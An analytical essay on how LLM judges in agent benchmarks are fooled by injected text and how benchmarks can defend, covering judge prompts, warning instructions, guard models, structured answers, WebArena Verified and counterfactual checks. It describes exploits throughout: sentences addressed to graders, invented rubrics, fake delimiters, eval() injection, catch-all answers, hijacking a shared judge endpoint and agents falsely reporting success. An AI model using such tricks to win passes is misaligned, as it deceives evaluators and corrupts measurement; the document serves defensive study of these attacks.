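In the appendix of *LiveBrowseComp*, the judge's prompt doesn't match the rule for parsing its replies. Under the rule, a reply starting with "A" counts as correct and one starting with "B" as incorrect. But the printed prompt tells the judge to start with the extracted answer and give "yes" or "no" further down. A reply in that format would begin with neither letter, and the program would mark the answer wrong after five failed attempts to parse it. The benchmark reports many correct answers, so the appendix can't accurately describe the code that ran. If the rule about letters is real, a reply that began "Although the response is wrong" would count as a pass because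 it starts with "A".

### Published judge prompts

Judge prompts published in 2026 vary widely in how much protection they include. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe one of the most careful. Their judge grades answers to difficult science and reasoning questions when a simple rule can't match the answer to the reference. They put the grading rules in the system message, the part of a chat prompt meant for the developer's instructions. The student's response, the reference answer and any answer options go in a separate user message as fields of a JSON object.

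| Judge prompt | How the answer goes in | Guidance about text in the answer | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveBrowseComp* | Bare, after a label | None | Several labelled lines |
| Li and colleagues, before adding defences | Bare, after a label | None | A score |
| Liu and colleagues | Between start and end markers | Treat it all as the output under review, and mark down adversarial content | One whole number |
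| WebArena, as repaired by Wang and colleagues | Between tags, with closing tags removed | None listed | Text with a verdict line |
| Li, Song and colleagues | As a field in a JSON object | Treat every field as data | A JSON object with a verdict field |

LiveBrowseComp's prompt puts the agent's response before the reference answer and gives both plain labels in square brackets. A response could therefore include a false reference answer with the same label, and the judge would read it before the real one. The undefended template in the June 2026 grading study has markers around the developers' own scoring rubric but none around the student's answer.

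The prompt from Li, Song and colleagues also requires the judge to quote the exact words it took as the final answer. A program can check that those words appear in the response, and a person can see what the judge graded. In the pending-orders example, the quotation should be "5", so an invented grading rule in its place would be obvious. Li, Song and colleagues designed the prompt for ordinary grading and don't report testing it against injected text, so its advantage over tags is plausible but unmeasured.

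Markers and warnings can fail together. When gpt-oss-120b used the prompt from Liu and colleagues to grade the refusal to write a 350-word essay, its reasoning included the words "There's no adversarial content", and the model gave the refusal a 9, the top score.

This attack was unusually strong because the model that wrote the response had trained against a judge that imitated gpt-oss-120b. A hand-written sentence would probably be less effective.

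### Three warnings tested on student answers

Li and colleagues tested preventative instructions on their five automatic graders. There were three instructions, plus a version that combined them:

- **Trust boundary.** Placed before the student's answer, this puts markers around the answer and tells the grader to treat everything inside as untrusted.
- **Adversarial-content check.** Placed after the answer, this lists common tricks, such as invented rubrics, changes of role and fake delimiters, and tells the grader to disregard them.
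- **Final grading constraint.** Also placed after the answer, this tells the grader to use only the official rubric and the valid range of scores. Empty or purely adversarial answers get the lowest score.

They also tested guard models, which are separate language models that screen an answer for injected text before the grader sees it. PIGuard performed best.

The table shows the share of answers whose scores rose. The "no defence" column is a simple average across the study's four datasets.

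| Grader | Commands, no defence | Commands, with instructions | Commands, with PIGuard | Invented examples, with instructions | Invented examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

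The instructions helped against hand-written commands, but not reliably. They worked well for Qwen3-4B but made hardly any difference to Llama-3.1-8B. Some of GPT-5 mini's remaining 54% is probably random variation, since its average gain fell by more than half, from 23% of the scale to about 11%. Gemini's average gain fell only from 43% to 32%.

The instructions helped much less against the invented examples. For Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate was 85% without the instructions and 84% with them. This makes sense because the examples contain no commands to warn against.

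The instructions changed the scores of ordinary answers by less than 1% on average, so a benchmark has little reason to leave them out. But a developer who adds a paragraph of warnings may wrongly treat the problem as solved.

Li and colleagues compared how much each instruction reduced Qwen3-4B's attention to an injected sentence. They used attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of a prompt influences what the model writes next. The trust boundary cut attention to the injected sentence by 54.5%, the final constraint by about 32% and the content check by about 28%. They suggest that the trust boundary did best because it comes before the untrusted text. They don't report a separate success rate for each instruction.

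That guess is reasonable, but the instructions differ in both wording and position, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A model can also attend to an instruction without following it, and the evidence comes from one small model. A simple experiment would compare the flip rates when the same instruction comes before the answer and when it comes after.

The content check also relies on the grader, a language model, to notice fake delimiters, which it will do only some of the time. Escaping the answer in code is more reliable because it always removes exact copies of the delimiters.

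PIGuard's figures look much better than those for the instructions, but they depend on generous scoring. Whenever PIGuard flagged an answer, Li and colleagues gave it the score it had received without the injection. The operators of a real benchmark wouldn't have that score, so they would have to clean the answer, fail it or send it to a person.

PIGuard rarely flagged honest student answers, but students seldom quote commands from web pages, whereas a web agent might. Guard models can also fail badly on unfamiliar attacks. OSS-Guard, another guard model in the study, caught 96% of the answers with hand-written commands but only 3% of those with invented examples.

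### Training models to respect the boundary

Warnings would work better if models had learned to keep instructions and data apart, and researchers have tried to train them to do so. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) summarises the main methods. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate fields with reserved delimiters, then trains the model to prioritise the instruction field. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the good output in pairs of good and bad outputs, and Meta SecAlign applies this to larger models. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritise system-level instructions over user-supplied content.

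A judge prompt benefits from instruction-hierarchy training only if it uses the roles the model was trained on. The prompt from Li, Song and colleagues uses them by putting the rules in the system message and the student's response in the user message. WebArena's `fuzzy_match` template is a single string that doesn't use these roles to separate the instructions from the text being judged.

The same paper on surface heuristics links this kind of training to shortcuts that make models refuse harmless requests and reason less. A judge with a similar shortcut might mark down an honest answer for quoting a command.

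The early methods did well against fixed lists of attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that StruQ and Meta SecAlign gave essentially no protection against adaptive attackers, who see which attempts fail and revise them.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each defence. On a small Qwen3 model, these fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On a Llama model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, a group that included PIGuard. PIGuard's good results on student answers may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who can practise against it.

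*SecPO* (October 2026) does better than earlier training. It trains on injections that adapt to the model rather than on a fixed list written in advance. The mean success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. Llama-3.1-8B didn't become noticeably less capable, averaging 46.9% on six ordinary benchmarks before the training and 47.5% after. The researchers also trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the injections they had generated with Llama-3.1-8B, so they didn't have to generate new ones.

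This is a large improvement, though roughly one attack in eleven still worked. The method is available only to benchmarks whose judge is an open-weight model that the developers can train. Users of a closed judge depend on whatever training its provider has done. These studies tested assistants and agents, so a developer would still need to measure how well a trained model resists injection when grading answers.

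*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an alternative, which is to check a model's output with ordinary code. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine different set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a program that checked each reply before sending it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easy to write when the developer knows which secrets to look for. It doesn't transfer directly to a judge, because the judge's output is the same word, "correct", whether or not the verdict is deserved.

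## Structured answers and scoring without a judge

Even with delimiters, warnings and special training, a language model still reads the agent's text. A benchmark can avoid this by asking the agent for a structured answer, in named fields with fixed types, and having ordinary code compare each field with the reference answer. The same answer then always gets the same score, and no part of the grader can follow an instruction written in English.

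### Why a sentence in a number field does nothing

For the pending-orders task, the agent might return:

```
{"pending_orders": 5}
```

The code gives a score of zero because the number isn't 3. If the agent adds a sentence addressed to the grader, the field contains a string where it should hold a number, so the answer fails like any other wrong value.

Whether code or an LLM reads a field matters more than the field's type. A product name has to go in a text field, where an agent can write any sentence it likes, but the code compares that text with the reference name and fails the answer if they differ. The same check works when an honest agent quotes a customer review that contains a command. The answer passes if the quote matches the reference review and fails otherwise, regardless of the command.

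A structured answer is still vulnerable to prompt injection if an LLM judge reads any of its fields. Suppose the JSON has an `explanation` field and a language model decides whether the explanation is good enough. JSON encoding stops the agent from forging the end of the field, but the judge can still follow an instruction inside it, so the benchmark has the same problem as with `ua_match`.

People can easily confuse a structured answer from the agent with a structured reply from the judge, because both are often JSON objects.

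| What has a fixed structure | What reads the agent's text | Can an injected sentence change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer, compared by code | Code | No |
| The agent's answer, with a text field for a judge | A language model | Yes |
| Only the judge's reply | A language model | Yes, although the program will read the verdict correctly |

The "No" in the first row assumes that the code only compares the answer. Declaring an answer's type protects a benchmark only if the grader checks the type before doing anything else with the answer. AgentBench, another benchmark in the BenchJack audit, has fully deterministic scoring and no judge. Its database tasks specify that an answer must be a list of strings, but Wang and colleagues found that the grading code didn't enforce this. If an answer looked like a Python list, the code passed it to `eval()`, a function that runs text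 as a program. An answer could therefore replace the grader's own comparison function, and BenchJack's exploit passed all 300 database tasks this way. Replacing `eval()` with a parser that accepts only plain values such as strings and numbers stopped this attack.

### The WebArena Verified audit

The most complete example for web agents is *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), a revision of WebArena published by the software company ServiceNow. The researchers audited all 812 tasks, fixed evaluations that didn't fit their tasks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They kept the original websites but removed both the substring search and the judge.

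In the original benchmark, the agent's answer was a plain string, such as the name of a product. ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema* replaces the string with a JSON object that has four fields.

| Field | Contents | Role in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| `task_type` | Whether the agent retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page | Must match |
| `status` | Success, or one of five error codes | Must match |
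| `retrieved_data` | A list of values for retrieval tasks, otherwise null | Must match |
| `error_details` | An explanation of any failure, in free text | None |

All the items in `retrieved_data` must have the same type, and counts should be numbers rather than strings. The `error_details` field still accepts free text, but it is used only for debugging. If a researcher later used a language model to read that field and sort the failures, an injected sentence could distort the analysis without affecting the score.

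The error codes replace the old "N/A" and cover missing items, actions the site doesn't support, lack of permission, invalid input and unexpected failures. If a shop doesn't list a contact number, the agent should return the code for a missing item, and the grader checks for exactly that code. This covers much of what `ua_match` checked, because an agent that blames a permission problem returns a different code and fails.

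Codes also reduce the score an agent can get by giving up. ServiceNow estimates that a guess among *M* possible codes will be right about 1/*M* of the time. If the revision kept WebArena's 36 unachievable tasks, random guessing among five codes would pass about seven of them, or 0.9% of the benchmark, compared with the 4.4% that an empty reply used to pass. The 1/*M* estimate is a little low, because an agent can always give the most common code, and questions about missing information may well make up most of these tasks.

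If a benchmark has only one code for failure, an agent doesn't have to guess which one to return. OSWorld, a desktop benchmark scored by software, passed any agent on an infeasible task if its last action declared failure. A fix required the agent to take a few other actions first. BenchJack's next exploit waited a few times before declaring failure, and it passed 29 of 369 tasks.

### Task 108, from raw answer to score

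ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* includes a recorded run of task 108, which asks for an online store's monthly count of successful orders from January to May 2023. The agent returned a JSON object with retrieval as the task type, success as the status and no error details. Its `retrieved_data` field held one small object per month, such as `{"month": "Jan", "count": 12}`. The five objects contained these values:

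| Month, as the agent wrote it | Orders |
|---|---|
| Jan | 12 |
| Feb | 7 |
| March | 5 |
| April | 9 |
| May | 5 |

The grading code turns this into a score in four steps.

1. It parses the response as JSON. If that fails, the task scores zero.
2. It converts each value to a standard form that depends on the value's type. "Jan" becomes "january", "March" becomes "march" and 12 becomes 12.0. ServiceNow calls this type-aware normalisation.
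3. It compares the task type, the status and the five pairs of months and counts with the expected values. A setting for each task, which ServiceNow's *AgentResponseEvaluator* documents, determines whether the items must be in the same order.
4. Everything matches, so the response check scores 1.0. Task 108 has no other checks, so this is also the score for the task.

The whole task would have failed if the agent had reported 8 orders for April instead of 9, or if it had replaced the 9 with a sentence about grading.

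March and May both have 5 orders, so a search for "5" would succeed even if the agent had left out one of those months. WebArena needed a judge for the question about walking and driving times partly because the grader had to work out which time belonged to which mode of travel. In a structured answer, the agent puts each value in a named field, so code can check it.

Normalisation does the judge's other main job, which was to recognise the same date or duration in different formats. But "2:58" could mean nearly three hours or nearly three minutes, so the question has to specify the unit or format. ServiceNow writes such requirements into the task. For example, task 107, from the same template as task 108, requires the agent to return a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field.

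The result file records the raw, normalised and expected values together, so anyone who disputes a verdict can find the value that caused it. A judge's stated reasons do not reliably show this. The file also includes checksums, short codes that change if the grading program or the task data changes, so researchers can tell whether two scores came from the same version of the test.

ServiceNow gives two reasons for removing the judge. Changes to a prompt can no longer shift the scores, and scoring becomes deterministic, whereas a language model's verdicts vary from run to run. ServiceNow doesn't list injection as a reason, so resistance to it is a by-product. Removing the judge still protects better than any of the prompt defences, because there is no judge's verdict left for an injection to flip. Wang and colleagues likewise say that deterministic scoring removes judge injection entirely.

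### Checking what the agent did

A structured answer can be false. For example, an agent can report that it changed something and succeeded even if it never posted the forum question about needing a car in New York. In ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task therefore has one check on the agent's response, and tasks that involve navigation or changes usually also have at least one check on the network trace.

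The trace is a log of the requests the browser sent and the replies it received. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the code can check the address of a page, the page the browser came from, the server's status code and any data submitted through a form. For the forum task, it could look for a successful submission to the right forum with the right text, which the lying agent's trace wouldn't contain. A task scores 1.0 only if all its checks pass, so a plausible response can't make up for a missing request.

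The two checks also catch agents that open the right page but never report the information the user asked for. The original WebArena passed such agents on some tasks because it checked only the final page. The revised benchmark fails them because the task type should have been retrieval.

An evaluator can't use the trace to confirm that particular text appeared on a page or to inspect the state of a program running in the browser. The trace shows that the server accepted a request, which is weaker evidence than the stored post. El hattami and colleagues describe verifying the website's backend state for tasks that change something, but the documentation for the public release lists only response checks and network checks.

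The developer's own program also saves the response and the trace, so a developer who wanted to cheat could edit the trace before submitting it. The deterministic scoring code would pass the edited file every time, because it doesn't check whether the trace is genuine.

### One answer that passed 52 tasks

Scoring code can also be too lenient. In their first repair of WebArena, Wang and colleagues blocked the agent's access to the reference answers and limited `must_include` to 4 KB of text, but kept its substring search. BenchJack then found one fixed answer that passed 52 of the 812 tasks, or 6.4%. The answer listed every whole number from 0 to 999 and a few common words such as "yes", "no" and "none". It contained no instructions, and the agent could submit it without reading the question.

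The exploit worked on tasks with one short reference answer, such as "2" for a question that begins "how many". For these tasks, the code splits the agent's answer into words and looks for the reference among them. That prevents "2" from matching the middle of "120", but any answer that contains "2" as a separate word still matches.

A shorter limit wouldn't fix this. The thousand numbers and the spaces between them take up about 3,900 characters and barely fit into 4 KB, but a 100-character limit would still allow every number from 0 to 36, which would include the answers to many counting questions.

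Comparing whole values prevents an agent from passing by listing many possible answers. The expected value is a list containing one number, so a list of a thousand numbers doesn't match it. An agent can still guess, but it can submit only one guess. Always answering "2" passes only the tasks whose answer is 2, although always answering "yes" might pass about half of the yes-or-no questions.

The comparison also has to be strict. AgentBench's grader originally compared multi-row answers as sets, which ignore repeated rows. In task 108, a comparison that ignored repeats would treat the counts 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5 as equal to 12, 7, 5 and 9. The BenchJack checklist recommends testing a normaliser with wrong answers. This is good advice because a function that makes different formats equal can easily make different answers equal too.

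Wang and colleagues then repeated the process, with BenchJack attacking the repaired benchmark in each round and a second coding agent patching the flaws BenchJack found. Within three rounds, exploits no longer passed any tasks in WebArena or OSWorld. In AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro, the other two benchmarks in this experiment, exploits passed fewer than 10% of tasks by the end.

The paper describes WebArena's first set of patches in detail but not the later ones, so readers can't tell whether the string comparison became stricter or the coding agent closed the gap in some other way. The zero result means only that BenchJack couldn't build a working exploit, not that none exists.

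### Correct work that fixed rules reject

Critics of grading by code usually make the opposite complaint, that it fails agents that did the job. In *AgentRewardBench*, a benchmark for evaluating judges of web agents, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) write that rule-based checks may not always recognise successful runs and are hard to extend to new tasks. Missing successful runs lowers scores, and it can change rankings if some agents phrase answers or use websites in ways the rules don't cover.

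Better rules can recover some of these successes. On the one baseline agent that El hattami and colleagues evaluated, the revised benchmark had about 11% fewer false negatives (correct runs marked as failures) than the original. The abstract doesn't make clear whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points, and one agent is limited evidence. Still, the result shows that a benchmark can stop using a judge and recognise more correct work than before.

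Structured answers add some false negatives. In an example from ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the code can't parse a response that lacks the double quotes JSON requires, so the task scores zero even if the answer is right. ServiceNow argues, plausibly, that modern models rarely struggle to produce valid JSON. A model service that enforces the format would prevent most of the remaining errors. The result file labels these cases "error" rather than "failure", so a researcher can report them separately.

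Mistakes in the documentation may cause more trouble than missing quotes. ServiceNow's pages call the fields `action` and `results` in some places and `task_type` and `retrieved_data` in others. Unless the grading code accepts both, a good agent could score zero on every task because its developer followed the wrong page.

Other errors come from choosing the wrong label. If a user asks to see the merge requests assigned to them, one agent might open the page and another might list the requests in its answer. Both seem reasonable, but at most one matches the expected task type. Error codes can be ambiguous too. A button that doesn't appear for an ordinary user could mean that the site doesn't support the action or that the user lacks permission.

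Checks on the browser's route can be too strict in the same way. One of ServiceNow's examples requires the agent to reach the store's order page from the dashboard. An agent that typed the address directly would apparently fail, although the user would see the same page.

El hattami and colleagues say existing agents need only minimal changes to work with the new format. Such changes weren't enough for the web agent Baya, and its developers kept WebArena's original evaluators for some tasks. On those tasks, they got the corrected reference answers but not the new format's protection against injection.

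### When the question has to change

Some questions don't have answers that fit into fields. One group of WebArena tasks asked for the main criticisms of a product and told the agent to extract the relevant sentences. Two careful readers could choose different sentences, so exact comparison would mark at least one of them wrong. ServiceNow rewrote these tasks to ask for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer.

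The new question has a definite answer, but it tests a different ability. The original required the agent to read reviews, recognise complaints and decide which were important. Now the agent has to find the star ratings, filter by them and copy the titles without missing any. It could get full marks without being able to tell a complaint from a compliment. The expected answer now leaves out serious criticisms in four-star reviews and includes two-star reviews with titles like "Nice colour".

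This is a reasonable trade for a benchmark that mainly tests navigation, since finding every low-rated review takes careful browsing, but it would be a poor one for a test of how well an agent summarises opinions. In either case, scores on the revised and original tasks aren't directly comparable, because a difference could come from the questions, the grading or both.

The name WebArena Verified Hard can mislead because sources give different sizes for the subset. The paper describes it as a set of 137 difficult tasks, whereas ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the page for the downloadable software, gives 258.

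The rewriting also takes a lot of work. People had to review every task, reference answer and evaluator by hand, and anyone who adds a task has to specify the answer format and expected values. A judge needs only a question and a reference answer, which helps explain why new benchmarks keep using judges.

### The case for judges

*Surfer 2* instead replaced WebArena's string matching with GPT-4.1 judges, for good reasons. A judge can reject an answer that includes the right value among many wrong ones, which `must_include` accepts, and can allow a trivial difference in wording, which `exact_match` rejects. The paper counts 176 `must_include` tasks and 45 `exact_match` tasks, so string matching risks being too lenient on about four times as many tasks as it risks being too strict. A judge would very probably reject the list of a thousand numbers that passed 52 tasks.

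But these arguments apply more to WebArena's string checks than to scoring with code. Comparing whole values also rejects the list, and normalising them also allows differences in format. The judge's advantage is that it can handle open questions and unexpected wording without anyone redesigning the tasks.

Scoring with code still requires checking the reference answers. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 tasks by hand, including one with a reference answer of 24 orders when the right number was 21. Its agent scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them. Wrong reference answers cause scoring mistakes whether code or a judge makes the comparison.

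Using judges for all the string matching also exposes much more of the benchmark to injection. Wang and colleagues count 335 WebArena tasks that depend only on `string_match`. If a judge decides all of them, it decides 41% of the benchmark, compared with about 15% at most in the original. If an agent fails 30% of the judged tasks and injection flips 30% of those failures to passes, its score would rise by 3.7 points instead of 1.4. These figures don't account for any protection from the majority vote that the team used.

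LLM judges also make errors without prompt injection. *Surfer 2* puts the error rate of language-model evaluation at 5% to 10%, which would mean 17 to 34 wrong verdicts on 335 tasks. Some would cancel out, but the rest could easily determine which of two agents with similar scores ranks higher.

A benchmark can also let code decide the score and use a judge to check the code. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on websites that imitate designs from different periods of the web. It has 231 goals, each on six versions of a site, for 1,386 tasks. Every task has a deterministic verifier built from functions like WebArena's. Ishmam and Marino describe the verifiers as "mostly free of LLM dependence", which implies that a language model still has a small role.

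Their online shop is an example of designing a task so that a program can score it without a judge. They changed the shop to generate a unique confirmation code after each order. A program can compare the code an agent reports with the correct one, and the agent can't easily produce the correct code without placing the order.

Ishmam and Marino report that the verifiers agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs by their teacher agent, which follows plans refined by people to produce training data. The teacher attempted 768 training tasks, and the judge accepted 757 of the runs. If the comparison covered all 768, the verifiers and the judge disagreed on only one run. The high agreement is good evidence that the verifiers rarely reject work a judge would accept, which is the usual worry about fixed rules. It's much weaker evidence that they catch failures, because the judge rejected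 only 11 runs, and a verifier that passed every run would still have agreed with the judge 98.6% of the time.

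## Isolating the judge

Some tasks need a judge because fixed code can't score them. Developers can still limit the harm that an injected sentence does by isolating the judge, which can mean three different things:

- **System isolation** keeps the agent away from the judge's process, credentials and network endpoint (the address where programs send requests to a model).
- **Information isolation** limits what the judge reads.
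- **Authority isolation** stops one verdict from deciding the score alone.

A benchmark can isolate the judge in one of these ways without the others. For example, a judge on a locked-down server will still read an injected sentence if the grading code includes it in the judge's input.

### One endpoint for the agent and the judge

In the WebArena set-up that Wang and colleagues attacked, a single setting set the endpoint for both the agent's model and the judge, so the program that replaced the agent's model could also answer the judge's requests.

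A developer could cause a similar problem by accident. To test a model on their own server, they would change the endpoint to that server's address. The judge's requests could then go there too, and the model under test would grade its own answers.

To prevent this, the judge needs its own endpoint and credentials, which the agent's program can't read or change. The benchmark's operator also has to run the judge, because a developer who runs the whole evaluation on their own computer controls both endpoints. The published list of repairs to WebArena doesn't include a separate endpoint. BenchJack's next exploit used only weak string matching, so it isn't clear whether the earlier method still worked.

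Wang and colleagues also blame the shared endpoint for injection, writing that the judge reads the agent's text as instruction because the grading rules and the answer both arrive through it. This confuses sharing an endpoint with sharing a prompt. The rules and the answer arrive together because the code pastes them into one prompt, which it would still do if the judge had its own endpoint.

| Change to the benchmark | Can someone replace the judge? | Does an injected sentence reach a judge? |
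|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Separate endpoint | No | Yes |
| Delimiters and escaping | Yes | Yes, marked as the agent's text |
| Scoring by code alone | There is no judge | No |

### Which repairs held

Wang and colleagues repaired all ten benchmarks, attacked them again, and looked for what the successful repairs had in common. The best predictor of success was whether the bytes the grader reads came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. The table covers the eight benchmarks they use as examples.

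| Benchmark | Separation they describe | Tasks passed by the new exploit |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Missing | 17 of 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | Missing | 228 of 241 |
| SkillsBench | Missing | 79 of 88 |
| NetArena | Missing | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Present | 171 of 731 |
| AgentBench | Present for one step | 135 of 903 |
| OSWorld | Present | 29 of 369 |
| MLE-bench | Present | 74 of 75 |

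MLE-bench is the exception because its repair moved the private answers out of the agent's container but left the original row numbers in the public test files, so the agent could look up the answers in the source data. The pattern also depends on how the benchmarks are classified, since Wang and colleagues elsewhere list AgentBench and OSWorld as examples of harmful sharing. Still, the gap between most of the separated benchmarks and the rest is large.

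When the task is to answer a question, the grader has to rely on text the agent wrote. In a software task, the grader can instead run tests in a clean container and read a log that the agent never touched. System isolation can protect the reference answers, the scoring code and the judge, but the judge will still receive the agent's text unless the benchmark also limits what the judge reads.

### Extracting a claim before judging it

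Item J4 of the BenchJack checklist recommends evaluating extracted features, such as specific claims or action sequences, instead of full trajectories. The same idea could work for a final answer:

1. A language model, the extractor, reads the question and the agent's answer and returns only the claim, such as the number 5.
2. Code checks that the claim has the right type and length.
3. The judge compares the claim with the reference answer, or code does so if the comparison is simple.

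In the pending-orders example, the judge would receive "5" without the sentence addressed to it. But the extractor is also a language model, so the agent could try to inject it instead.

How much this would help the agent depends on whether the extractor's prompt includes the reference answer. If it does, an injected sentence can get the extractor to return that answer, "3", as the agent's claim. If it doesn't, the extractor can't copy the answer. The injection might make it return another number, but the agent could have submitted that number anyway. The judge in LiveBrowseComp lacks this protection because it extracts and compares in a single call that includes the reference answer.

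Extraction offers weaker protection when the claim is a sentence, as in `ua_match`, because the extractor could copy the injected text into the claim. It can also damage honest answers. If an agent writes that the page lists 5 orders but 2 have already shipped, an extractor might return 5 instead of 3. The checklist covers J4 in only one line, and Wang and colleagues report no test of it, so how much it helps is uncertain.

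### Evidence the agent didn't write

A judge can also rely on screenshots or the state of the website instead of the agent's account. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge called WebJudge that doesn't use the agent's final answer. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task description and lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy.
2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
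3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the agent's list of actions, then decides whether the run succeeded.

The agent can't inject the first step because that step uses only the task description.

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on six agents, using 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run. WebJudge's verdicts matched their labels on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. A cheaper version, with a small model trained to select the screenshots, reached 87.0%.

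Xue and colleagues compared their judge with the one from *WebVoyager* (2024), which introduced a web agent and an automatic way to grade it on live sites. The WebVoyager judge reads the task, the screenshots and the agent's final response. It agreed with people on 73.9% of runs with GPT-4o and 78.7% with o4-mini. They found that made-up claims in the final responses often led the WebVoyager judge to pass failed runs. In one example of such a claim, a user wanted cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent's response included cars in Wisconsin and California.

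A developer could add a rule that the screenshot prevails when it contradicts the answer. This would help with the cars, if a screenshot showed where they were. But many false claims can't be checked against any screenshot. In another example, an agent claimed to have found the most recent job listing without sorting the results by date. A screenshot of the listing wouldn't contradict that claim, so the judge also needs a rule for unsupported claims. If it accepts them by default, the agent can still pass by making things up. Both rules would be ordinary text in the judge prompt, so injected text could include an instruction to ignore them.

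WebJudge's higher agreement is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the final answer, because WebJudge also selects screenshots and reads the list of actions. The human annotators also worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots, so if an agent opened the right orders page but wrongly answered "5", the run could look successful to both WebJudge and the annotators. This kind of judge therefore suits tasks that change something or reach a page, while tasks that ask a question still need a separate check of the answer.

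WebJudge also reads some text that the agent wrote, because the list of actions includes whatever the agent typed into a form, such as an email address. In a second test, on runs from *AgentRewardBench*, Xue and colleagues attached the agent's reasoning to each action, so the judge could read the kind of text that *Gaming the Judge* rewrote to produce false passes.

Screenshots can also contain planted text, whether a stranger posted it or the agent typed it into the page. WebJudge's second step prompts a model to describe each image, including any text, so a planted sentence could pass into the description and then into the final judgement. *Gaming the Judge* assumes in its experiments that the agent can't manipulate its environment, which is false for any task in which the agent can write a post or a review.

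The website's state is safer evidence only if code reads it, because an LLM judge that reads a forum post also reads any sentence injected into it.

### Making the judge agree with a rule

Authority isolation limits what the judge's verdict can do, because the judge will sometimes obey an injected sentence. Item J5 of the checklist recommends cross-checking the judge's scores with rule-based checks where possible.

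A developer could use the rules only to find suspicious verdicts. *AgentRewardBench* cites an earlier study of four judges on a GPT-4 agent's WebArena runs, in which the best judge agreed with the benchmark's rule-based evaluator 80.6% of the time. At that rate, a developer who sent every disagreement to a person would need human review for about 158 WebArena tasks instead of all 812.

Alternatively, the benchmark could pass a run only if both the rules and the judge accept it. This rejects more false passes but also more real successes. Xue and colleagues report the following figures for WebArena runs, measured against human labels.

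| Grader | Share of its passes that were real successes | Share of real successes it passed |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena's rules | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 72.6% | 82.4% |
| Both required, if their errors were independent | about 94% | about 44% |

The last row is calculated from the other two and the agents' average success rate of about 38%. It shows how much adding a second grader can hurt the evaluation when both graders try to answer the same question.

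Requiring a pass from two graders makes more sense when each checks something different. In REAL's combined tasks, code checks the site and a judge checks the answer, so an agent that never made the required change fails even if an injected sentence in its answer persuades the judge to pass it.

The protection depends on how often the agent fails the part of the task that code checks. In the earlier example, a 30% flip rate raised the score by 1.8 percentage points. If only a quarter of the failed runs had made the right change, the gain would fall to 0.45 points. If every failed run had made the right change and failed only because its answer was wrong, the code would offer no protection, because the judge would still decide the outcome.

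### Grading against a false answer

A judge that compares an answer with the reference should change its verdict when the reference changes. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, turned this into a test. They call an attack "blind" if the verdict depends on the question and the submitted answer but not on the true answer:

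verdict ⟂ true answer | question, submitted answer

To detect prompt injection, the grading code calls the judge twice, once with the true reference and once with a deliberately false one.

| Verdict with the true reference | Verdict with the false reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | Accept the answer |
| Correct | Correct | Flag an attack |
| Incorrect | Either | Reject the answer |

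Suppose the judge in the pending-orders example passes "5" because of an injected sentence. The code would then replace the reference "3" with a false answer, such as "penguin", and run the judge again. If the judge still follows the injected sentence, it passes "5" a second time, which exposes the attack. A "3" submitted without an injection would pass only the first time.

Liu, Kondo and colleagues tried this on 600 questions from six datasets. Each question had a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. The table gives counts out of 600.

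| Judge | Attacks accepted, true reference only | Attacks accepted, both references | Correct answers accepted, both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 568 |
| GPT-4o mini | 589 | 1 | 571 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 524 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 121 |

The test worked very well with the stronger judges and badly with some of the weaker ones. Llama accepted few attacks, but this isn't a success because it also flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers as attacks.

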